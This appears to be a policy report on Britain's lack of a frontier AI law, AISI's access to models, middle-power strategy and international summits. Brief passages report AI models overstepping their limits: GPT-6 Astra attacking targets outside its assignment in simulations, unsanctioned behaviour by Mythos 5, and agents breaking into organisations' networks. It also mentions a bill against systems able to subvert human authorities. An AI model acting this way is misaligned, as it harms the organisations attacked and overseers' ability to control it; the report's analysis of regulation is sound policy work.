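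Even so, AISI has published unfavourable findings about its suppliers' models. Four days after Politico's report, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its assignment in simulations. OpenAI still gave it a newer model within weeks. AISI also reported unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and shortly afterwards it did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic withheld the new model from every organisation outside the United States, so American policy is a more likely explanation than punishment.

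Both companies had already admitted to similar incidents, which made these findings easier to publish. Publishing a bad result that nobody else knows about would be a harder test of AISI's independence. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but outsiders can't tell whether AISI also leaves out results that are merely embarrassing.

A few weeks after each major release, AISI could publish when it received the model, what its testers could see, and whether the company asked for changes to the report. Commercial secrecy is a weak objection once a model is on sale. Some companies might refuse to take part on these terms, but AISI could publish those refusals too, which would give MPs the list they asked for in 2024.

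## Why has Britain no frontier AI law, and what could one achieve?

No British law requires developers to report accidents, delay a release or let AISI test a frontier model. Labour promised binding rules in 2024, but by December 2026 ministers had introduced no bill and set no timetable for one. Ministers are right that Britain is too small a market to impose very expensive rules on American companies, but several useful duties would cost those companies little. Waiting for an international agreement could postpone these duties until about 2030.

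### How the promise slipped

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 proposed neither a regulator nor a statute specifically for AI. Ministers wanted to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules", according to *AI Governance*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. They also wanted to stay flexible and encourage innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Existing regulators would apply common principles such as safety and fairness in their own fields, so the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices. This approach was sensible for a technology with thousands of uses, but it left nobody responsible for a general-purpose model before someone put it to use.

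Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, promised only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026).

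Press reports that summer suggested the bill would turn AISI into a separate public body and make companies' voluntary promises binding. Sixteen companies had promised at the Seoul summit to assess their models' risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) warned that not all of these promises would translate easily into law. For example, a company that has promised to set its own threshold can keep its promise by setting a very high one.

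Ministers planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit models to AISI for testing, but postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. They were supposed to have a draft ready by the end of 2024, but never published it. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, instead promised a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright. Elton John, Paul McCartney and other musicians were fighting a plan to let AI companies train models on their work unless they opted out. Widening the bill made rules for a few developers depend on settling the much larger dispute over copyright.

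In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence, organised the campaign. By late 2026 supporters of an AI bill wanted at least three different laws.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called in September for a broad law covering discrimination, privacy and automated decisions as well as dangerous models. Such a law might require approval before anyone released a high-risk system, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wanted a law aimed more directly at the safety of powerful models. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses the committee found in Britain's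 safeguards, from missing risk thresholds to poor protection for whistleblowers.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, so much would depend on the bill's powers to monitor and restrict "precursors". Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was likely to make little progress without government backing.

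The government's plans were much smaller. "We will legislate wherever necessary," said Narayan, the AI minister, on 12 October. He planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords, to help identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, replied that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*).

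On 20 November, six days late, the government replied to the human rights committee, emphasising the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Andy Burnham told MPs that countries should agree common principles before Britain passed further laws of its own. He acknowledged that the cyber bill did not fully deal with AI, according to Business Quarter.

### Is it reasonable to wait?

In July 2026, Narayan gave the best argument for waiting, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had used a law to get models before release. Britain was the only country besides the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at that stage, and it had gained this access by building expertise. Anyone who wanted a legal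 duty instead therefore had to explain why it would work better.

Narayan himself called the access "tenuous", but that autumn's dispute over Mythos 5.1 is weaker evidence for a law than it seems, because a British statute would not have removed the pressure from the White House, and a duty on products on sale in Britain would not have covered that model. A law would help more with a company that could share its model but preferred not to.

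A law could also give testers enough time. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan that AISI had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. He also said AISI could not verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail.

Ministers also argue that existing laws cover the uses of AI. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that regulators mostly check compliance after release, and that AI is more like the internet than a medicine, according to a transcript that witnesses had not had the chance to correct, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The committee replied in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that this leaves responsibility with a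 system's users instead of its designers. A hospital can check whether a chatbot gives patients bad advice, but it can't reasonably be expected to find out whether the underlying model would help someone make a virus.

The regulators are not well prepared for this job either. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute noted that the government had given them £10 million to build their AI skills, while allocating £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade. Ministers have already accepted that some dangers justify rules for developers. Narayan told the committee that developers would face distinct criminal liability over models that can create images of child sexual abuse.

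Another objection is that Britain can't control models built abroad. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan told Maynard, and he said the same of capable Chinese models that anyone can download. He wanted Britain to prepare for attacks instead of relying on containment. Preparation is necessary, but it works better if the government knows what is coming, and a law could make developers tell it. In October, when a journalist asked whether domestic safeguards were futile without the Americans, Narayan called them "an important part of the toolkit", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

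The fear of losing investment deserves some weight, since Britain wants American chips and data centres. Narayan said he had negotiated for 100,000 AI chips to come to Britain, and credited the government's "AI growth zones" with more than £28 billion of private investment. But California has a frontier law and still hosts several leading developers. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI laws include risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, IBTimes UK reported. He may expect such rules to hurt his competitors more than Anthropic, but he would find it hard to threaten to leave Britain over duties he had recommended.

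Burnham argues for agreeing international principles before Britain legislates. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than twenty, and Britain might have to rewrite a law that clashed with a later agreement. But he wants the G20 to adopt the Manchester Compact in November 2027. If ministers waited until then, introduced a bill early in 2028, and took a year to pass it and another to set up a regulator, the duties would begin in 2030. AISI's directors think AI research could speed up as early as 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to start on safeguards before the summit.

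The Commons business committee wanted ministers to seek international agreement and legislate at the same time. This seems the better plan, provided the bill is short and leaves technical details to regulations that ministers can change. Britain would also be better placed to ask other governments to bind their developers if it had already imposed some duties on companies.

### What other governments require

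Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

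The AI Office can test models, fine developers, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers don't need its approval before releasing a model, so a dangerous one could reach the public before the Office acts.

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws without waiting for Congress. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They rely much more on disclosure than on official testing.

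| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Can officials demand to test a model? | Yes | No | No |
| Can officials order its withdrawal? | Yes | No | No |
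| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine would equal about ten minutes' revenue. The American laws may still work through publicity and lawsuits, but their fines alone would not deter such a company.

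Developers already prepare safety documents for the EU and California, so Britain could ask for the same documents without giving them much extra work. Britain would need its own law to be sure of getting them, because the EU's AI Office has no duty to pass confidential material to the British government.

### What could a British law contain?

Parliament would first have to decide which models to cover. A compute threshold is easy to apply before training starts, because developers know roughly how many operations they plan to use. But DeepSeek's R1, trained with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall below both the European and the American thresholds. A capability threshold, such as the ability to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a company network, would measure the danger more directly, but nobody would know whether a model had crossed it until someone tested the model. The law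 could therefore use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need stronger safeguards.

The Tony Blair Institute recommended leaving technical thresholds out of the statute so that officials could update them. But a minister under pressure from companies could quietly raise a threshold until the law covered nobody. Parliament could prevent this by requiring a vote on each change.

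A law requiring companies to give AISI access to their models would have to define access. Burnham's office said in September that Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. But a company could satisfy a vague law by sending AISI the public version the day before its release. Parliament could require companies to provide a version without safeguards, the final version with them, and at least four weeks for testing. It could also give AISI more time if a company substantially changed its safeguards late in testing.

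Incident reporting would be less of a burden, since it need not delay any release. It should apply to developers as well as victims, because a hospital may know only that someone broke into its network, while the developer has the records that show its own agent did it. The law would also need to require developers to look for incidents, because otherwise a careless company would have less to report than a careful one. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its old tests.

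The Commons business committee also wanted independent checks on developers' safety claims. Companies told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but it found that their thresholds for safety differed. To keep auditors from being lenient with their clients, the regulator could choose the auditor and bill the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that Britain's AI assurance industry, which tests and checks AI systems, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That is optimistic for an industry that now adds a little over £1 billion, but a legal duty to have models audited would at least give it customers.

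Some of the committee's other proposals go much further. It wanted a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks its developer couldn't control. Powers over training would have little effect at first, because the leading American companies train their models outside Britain. The regulator could realistically suspend a closed service in Britain, since the company runs the model on its own computers. It would have to act on an open model before release, and even then a foreign developer could publish the model from abroad.

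These powers would probably be popular. In a poll by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88% of British people wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks, according to Mediafax. The result does not show how many would still agree if that meant losing a product they used every day.

Proposals differ on whether AISI itself should hold the new powers. The article on LabourList proposed making it the regulator, and it already has the necessary experts. The Tony Blair Institute and the Commons committee both wanted to keep it separate. One concern was that companies would trust AISI less if it could punish them. Another argument was that testers should supply evidence and leave enforcement to someone else. But a new regulator would have to compete with AISI for a very small number of experts.

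Keeping AISI separate from the regulator is still the better choice, because a regulator that relied on its own tests would be judging its own work. But separation would not make companies completely candid. If AISI had to pass every result to the regulator, a developer would be almost as guarded with AISI as with the regulator. Parliament could let AISI keep early research findings confidential and require it to report only serious dangers and the results of compulsory tests.

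### How much could Britain demand?

A company can avoid a British rule by leaving the British market. An imaginary developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, a profit margin of 40% and 3% of its sales in Britain would earn $20 billion in annual profit, $600 million of it from Britain. If a compulsory British test cost $20 million a year, the developer would reluctantly pay rather than leave.

If Britain required the developer to delay a new model's release everywhere by a month, and the developer lost a month's profit, the delay would cost it about $1.67 billion. That is almost three times what Britain is worth to it, so leaving would be cheaper. A market with 20% of the developer's sales, worth $4 billion to it, could impose the same delay because leaving would cost the developer more than complying.

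The company's size and margin don't affect this comparison. A month's delay costs one twelfth of a year's profit, so a regulator can impose it only if its market provides more than that share, or about 8.3%.

| Market's share of profit | Profit at stake each year | Longest worldwide delay it could impose per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $600 million | 11 days |
| 8.3% | $1.67 billion | One month |
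| 20% | $4 billion | 73 days |

If the developer released four models a year, Britain's 11 days would shrink to fewer than three for each.

The sum leaves out the developer's easiest option, releasing the model on time elsewhere and a month later in Britain. That would cost the developer only $50 million, so it would probably accept the delay. British officials could then check the model before British customers used it. But those customers would be waiting for the model while criminals abroad used it to attack them, so delaying release only in Britain would do much less for national security than delaying it worldwide.

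The sum is also based on a delayed company earning nothing for a month, but it would go on selling its older models. If the new model accounted for only a quarter of the profit, a month's delay would cost about $417 million, and staying in Britain would be worthwhile. The delay could cost far more if a rival used the month to win customers permanently. Companies do sometimes choose to wait. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to AP.

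Some developers also value Britain for more than their current sales there. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, other companies recruit researchers there, and all of them may expect British sales to grow. If other countries were likely to copy a British rule, a developer might fight it harder to discourage them, or comply early because it would soon have to comply elsewhere. The American government could also threaten tariffs or restrict British access to models on a company's behalf.

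Finally, the sum includes only the company's losses. If the developer left, British businesses, hospitals and scientists would lose its models, perhaps while their foreign competitors kept them. Ministers and the developer would both know this, so the developer might refuse to follow even a rule it could afford, expecting Britain to back down.

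## What influence can a mid-sized state have over frontier AI?

Britain's market is too small for it to force expensive rules on American developers, so it needs other ways to influence them. Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat, described a middle power as a state strong enough to stand without help, according to the Carnegie Endowment. No country outside the United States and China fits that description in frontier AI, because they all get the best models from companies that answer to one of those two governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which an AI middle power hosts no frontier developer but still affects how people use the models, perhaps because it is a large market or because its neighbours copy its laws. Britain does not fit this definition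 neatly, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### What Britain has and what it lacks

DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI asset, belongs to an American company. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at University College London and founded it with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. Having it in London still helps Britain because researchers move between the company, the universities and AISI, but its parent company, Alphabet, has the final say over what it builds and releases. Andy Burnham can get excellent advice from Hassabis, but Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August 2026. He remains DeepMind's chair and says he will spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

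British intelligence agencies have worked closely with American ones since the Second World War, which gives British officials a route to Washington that most countries lack. ai@cam's *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025) lists other British strengths: the universities, trusted regulators and the National Health Service, which could show whether AI systems work in real hospitals. It also says the government needs to coordinate these strengths better.

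Britain is much weaker in computing power. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and the Centre for Future Generations puts the whole of Europe's share at 5%. British start-ups want more. In three months, more than 200 applicants asked the government's Sovereign AI Fund for over 67 million hours of chip time, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, whose author works for a company that sells computing power. That equals about 7,600 chips running day and night for a year. The 100,000 chips that Narayan says he negotiated could provide those hours in four weeks, if their owners made them available.

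Those chips need electricity, and in 2023 British industry paid about four times as much for it as American industry. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) ranks Britain third in the world in AI, but private investors put $4.5 billion into British AI companies in 2024, compared with $109 billion for American ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index. A deal with the Trump administration was supposed to bring £150 billion of investment to Britain, but by July 2026 it was reportedly on hold, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026).

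Mid-sized states have tried at least five ways of turning assets like these into influence.

| Strategy | What it needs | Who can block it | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for others | Early access, and results that others trust | Developers and the American government | Britain |
| Mediate between Washington and Beijing | The confidence of both | Either of them | Singapore |
| Bargain together with other middle powers | Partners who refuse separate deals | Any partner that leaves | Canada |
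| Control a scarce supply | A product nobody else can make | Whoever supplies its parts | The Netherlands |
| Build models and data centres | Money, chips and electricity | Chip companies and the governments that license exports | France |

### Testing for others

Britain has made the most progress with testing. After AISI evaluated Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us", Reuters reported. Britain and Germany have since said they will collaborate on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. Norway, which does not belong to the International Network, reached an understanding with Britain in November. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway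 Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* says the two countries will explore sharing good practice in testing and what they know about the abilities and risks of advanced systems. This is useful, but agreeing to explore sharing is a weak commitment, and Norway gets no right to see a model.

Governments that learn about AI from AISI will probably worry about the dangers AISI has studied. This gives AISI influence, but only if those governments can act. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. None of the jurisdictions outside the European Union has a binding rule that makes model developers undergo evaluation, so even if AISI warned these governments about a model, they could not order its developer to submit to further tests.

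Britain also loses bargaining power when AISI shares its expertise. If AISI taught Norway everything it knew, the world would be a little safer, but Norway would need Britain less. A government that wanted safer AI more than prestige would still share that expertise.

### Mediating between Washington and Beijing

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that great powers cannot reliably verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, and that middle powers with technical expertise could mediate between them and certify their claims. For example, a British team might examine a Chinese model and tell Washington only whether it had passed an agreed test.

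But anything that hides a developer's work from its rivals also hides it from a mediator, so the American and Chinese governments would first have to order their companies to cooperate. Britain's intelligence ties with the United States help it in Washington, but they would also give China good reason to suspect that British testers would tell American intelligence more than they were supposed to.

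Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The Week quotes a Guardian journalist who compared the plan to Harold Macmillan's role as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan, British prime minister from 1957 to 1963, pressed Kennedy to keep negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviets offered three. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on inspections and banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside.

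Macmillan had two advantages that Burnham lacks. Britain tested nuclear weapons itself, so it had something to give up and a natural place in the negotiations. The negotiators could also leave underground tests out of the treaty and still have one worth signing. An AI agreement that covered only what can be detected from abroad would leave out most of what happens inside a data centre.

China is also building its own forum. In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs both the United States and China on board. As a mediator, Britain could suggest terms, but a deal would depend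 on both governments wanting one.

### Bargaining together

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney called for an alliance of middle powers at Davos in January 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* applied the idea to AI, proposing that the EU and countries like Britain, Canada, India and Japan share the cost of developing advanced models.

The nearest thing to a coalition on safety is the call for an international institution that Finland and Norway launched in September. Britain did not sign it, but Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wanted Britain to take up the subject during its G20 presidency, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) noted that the signatories, from Australia to the United Arab Emirates, are all arguably middle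 powers, and urged Britain to drive their coordination while taking a leading role in AI security.

Mid-sized states would have more influence if they acted together. A market must account for about 8.3% of a developer's profit to impose a month's worldwide delay, and four countries with 3% each would have 12%. They would still have enough if one country left, but not if two did, since the remaining share would fall to 9% and then 6%. The US government would therefore have to tempt away only two members, perhaps by offering them early access to new models, and each member would know that the others might accept.

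Middle powers still default to frameworks led by Washington when they have none of their own, according to Brookings. It cites as evidence Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing for AI. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. The EU joined in June 2026, after initial opposition from France.

The National's column about Carney gives a more hopeful example of states acting together. In September a dozen states, including Britain, Canada and France, backed a push to ban trade with Israeli settlements in the West Bank. But those states needed little from the settlements, whereas they all use American AI.

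The middle powers would also have to agree on what to ask for. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had rules or guidance in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Schwab and colleagues cite researchers who disagree about whether one region's rules would change how developers behave elsewhere. A developer can cheaply write thorough safety documents for one market and thin ones for the rest, but keeping a separate version of the model for each costs more. A coalition would therefore probably achieve more by demanding changes to the model itself.

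Chatham House (2026) is much more pessimistic. It argues that current conditions make global coordination "close to impossible" and that states should plan what they will do after an AI crisis. Middle powers could do a lot of that planning together. They could agree now on how to report incidents and whom to call, so that they aren't still arguing about definitions during a crisis.

### Holding something that others need

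ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends four approaches, including specialising in one part of the supply chain, of which ASML is a leading example. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the United States and China on the council that would run their draft treaty, so the Netherlands might get a seat before Britain.

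So far, though, the Dutch have mostly used this leverage at Washington's request. Under American pressure, they have kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. The machines depend on a light source from San Diego, so the Americans could retaliate if the Dutch used ASML against them. The National reported in December 2026 that a new American measure to keep chips out of China was meeting opposition in the Netherlands.

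If the Dutch government announced that ASML would supply only chipmakers whose AI customers accept independent safety tests, ASML would lose orders at once, but the threat would take effect slowly because chipmakers could keep using their existing machines for many years. A supply monopoly gives a country a strong claim to be consulted, but it is poorly suited to changing how a company in California tests its models.

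Britain has nothing quite like ASML. Arm, in Cambridge, designs processors used in most of the world's phones and many data centres, but a Japanese company owns most of it, and customers could move to other designs at some cost. According to the Bennett School (2026), the government's Sovereign AI unit invests like a venture capital firm and has put money into Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind offshoot that designs drugs. That may be a good investment, but a strong position in drug design gives a government no influence over the developers of frontier models. The Bennett School also describes Vietnam's plan to raise its share of the market for chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. If Vietnam succeeds, it will earn more, but its customers could still turn to the suppliers of the other 92%.

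### Building models at home

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, warned in October 2026 that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. The council wanted ministers to keep access to the best foreign models while exploring a publicly governed British model, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026).

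France has tried harder than Britain to have its own developer. Mistral, in Paris, recently raised $3.5 billion for data centres, according to The National. Yet Schwab and colleagues estimate that Mistral's models use too little computation to meet California's definition of a frontier model. In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre released a public model, Apertus, in 2025. It has up to 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of the Californian threshold. Its makers published the weights and documented the training data, so scientists can study it in ways that OpenAI does not allow.

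A British model of this kind would be useful for research and would keep people who know how to train one in public service. It would do less to protect Britain against losing access to American models, because anyone can already download open models that are only months behind the closed ones. It also would not make OpenAI more careful.

Some researchers therefore advise mid-sized states not to compete to build bigger models. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada should compete to put AI to use, and the Tony Blair Institute recommends that middle powers use open-source AI to gain influence. This is sensible economic policy but incomplete safety policy, because a country can be excellent at using AI in factories and have no say over what the next model can do. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026)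 adds that many separate national systems might be incompatible, which would also make common tests harder.

### When one strategy spoils another

Britain's hardest conflict is between staying close to Washington and staying independent of it. On 22 September 2026 Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on military AI and the protection of critical infrastructure. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes worries in Westminster about a "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn off technology British forces depend on. If the partnership grew closer, such a switch could disable more of that technology.

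But if Britain had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, Trump might have been less willing to restore AISI's access. No public evidence shows that Britain stayed out for that reason. Kendall said in April that working with other middle powers should not weaken the relationship with the United States. That is easy while the middle powers share testing methods, but it will be harder if they want to impose rules on American companies. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Middle powerhouse* argues that Britain, outside the EU and without reliable American support, lacks the scale to resist pressure from countries it depends on for AI. On that view, Britain would most need partners when the United States was putting pressure on it, which is also when joining them would be most likely to annoy Washington.

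Building models can conflict with testing and regulating them. If the British government owned a serious competitor to Anthropic, Anthropic would have a good reason to keep its secrets from AISI. A government may also be more lenient with its own developer. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, while Mistral was lobbying against them.

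### How four other countries are placed

Canada is strong in AI research and signed the September call. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants like-minded countries to build and govern AI together. Canada also has minerals that chipmakers and armies need. But it trades so heavily with the United States that it may be even more exposed to American pressure than Britain is.

Singapore has tried to mediate on a small scale. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China, who agreed on a list of priorities for safety research. It has also led joint tests for the International Network. Its market is too small for it to impose a rule on OpenAI by itself, which may be partly why the United States and China are both comfortable meeting there.

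France has a large developer, plenty of nuclear electricity and a vote on EU law, so it has more means than Britain to constrain foreign companies. It also has more reason to protect a company of its own. Like Britain, it was absent from the September call.

Switzerland has a public AI model and a long history of hosting negotiations between other countries, and it belongs to neither the EU nor the International Network. Its neutrality would make it a more plausible base for inspectors than Britain. But its testers have far less experience with unreleased models than AISI's, so the two countries would do better to work together than to compete.

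### The landmine treaty

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is the usual example of successful middle-power diplomacy. Brattberg (2021) lists it as an early example of an initiative that middle powers launched without great powers' help. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in 14 months to sign a ban. Norway hosted the final negotiations under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block the text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

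The landmine treaty achieved a lot even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Members destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013. The United States largely stopped using these mines, although it gave some to Ukraine in 2024.

Frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that made the landmine treaty possible. Many of the countries that signed the treaty had mines to destroy, so it reduced the danger even without the largest powers. The 22 leaders who signed the AI call govern places that train almost no frontier models. Mines were also cheap weapons of limited military value, whereas the American and Chinese governments think AI may decide which of them is stronger. Mines are also easy to define, while people still argue about which models count as frontier AI.

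The treaty has weakened where its members felt most threatened by a country outside it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave. Alexander Stubb, who launched the AI call, was Finland's president at the time. A ban on dangerous AI that left out the two largest developers would put its members under similar pressure.

Even so, the campaign's effect on American behaviour is encouraging. Middle powers could make some AI practices embarrassing enough that American companies avoid them even without a treaty. This would work best for practices that companies would lose little by giving up.

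### The Warnock report

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in Oldham, near Manchester, in 1978. Four years later the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead a committee on what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Scientists and doctors set up a voluntary licensing body the next year, and Parliament passed a law in 1990. At least a dozen countries adopted the 14-day limit in law or official guidance. Others did not, including Germany, which banned all research that harms embryos.

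Britain could regulate leading embryo researchers because they worked in British clinics and laboratories. It could make similar rules for Google DeepMind's staff in London, but not for OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco. Warnock's committee also chose a limit that anyone could understand and an inspector could check, allowing research only in the first 14 days of an embryo's development. People could apply that limit even if they disagreed about the embryo's moral status.

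For decades, Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research also forbade almost nothing that scientists could actually do. An American advisory board had suggested 14 days in 1979, and until 2016 no laboratory had reported keeping a human embryo alive for much longer than a week. A limit on AI capabilities would cost companies money much sooner, and Britain probably does not have the six years it took to turn a committee's report on embryo research into law.

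Britain could still look for an AI rule with the same advantages. One candidate is a ban on testing an AI agent's hacking skills on any computer connected to the public internet. Compliance would cost developers little compared with training a model, and evaluators inside a company could check it. The rule fits in one sentence, so other countries could easily copy it. Britain could begin by applying it to AISI and Google DeepMind's London staff. The rule might have prevented some of the break-ins of 2026, but it would not stop a company from building a model that nobody can control.

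## Can Britain turn summits into an international agreement?

Other countries may take decades to copy a good British rule, as they did with the limit on embryo research. Andy Burnham hopes to get an agreement among the G20 countries sooner, when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Britain is good at getting rival governments to sign the same text but has been much less successful at getting them to promise anything specific. Most of what it now wants depends on the American and Chinese governments.

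### What the four summits agreed

| Summit | Who signed the main text | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, and they would study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work out when a risk becomes severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | AI should be open, ethical, safe and sustainable |
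| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | To cooperate voluntarily on secure and trustworthy AI and spread its benefits |

The number of signatures grew as the summits moved away from catastrophic risks. None of the four texts is binding. Governments made their most specific promise in Seoul, where ministers wanted proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit. That summit produced no common thresholds, and the leaders who called for an international institution in September 2026 still left them to later negotiations.

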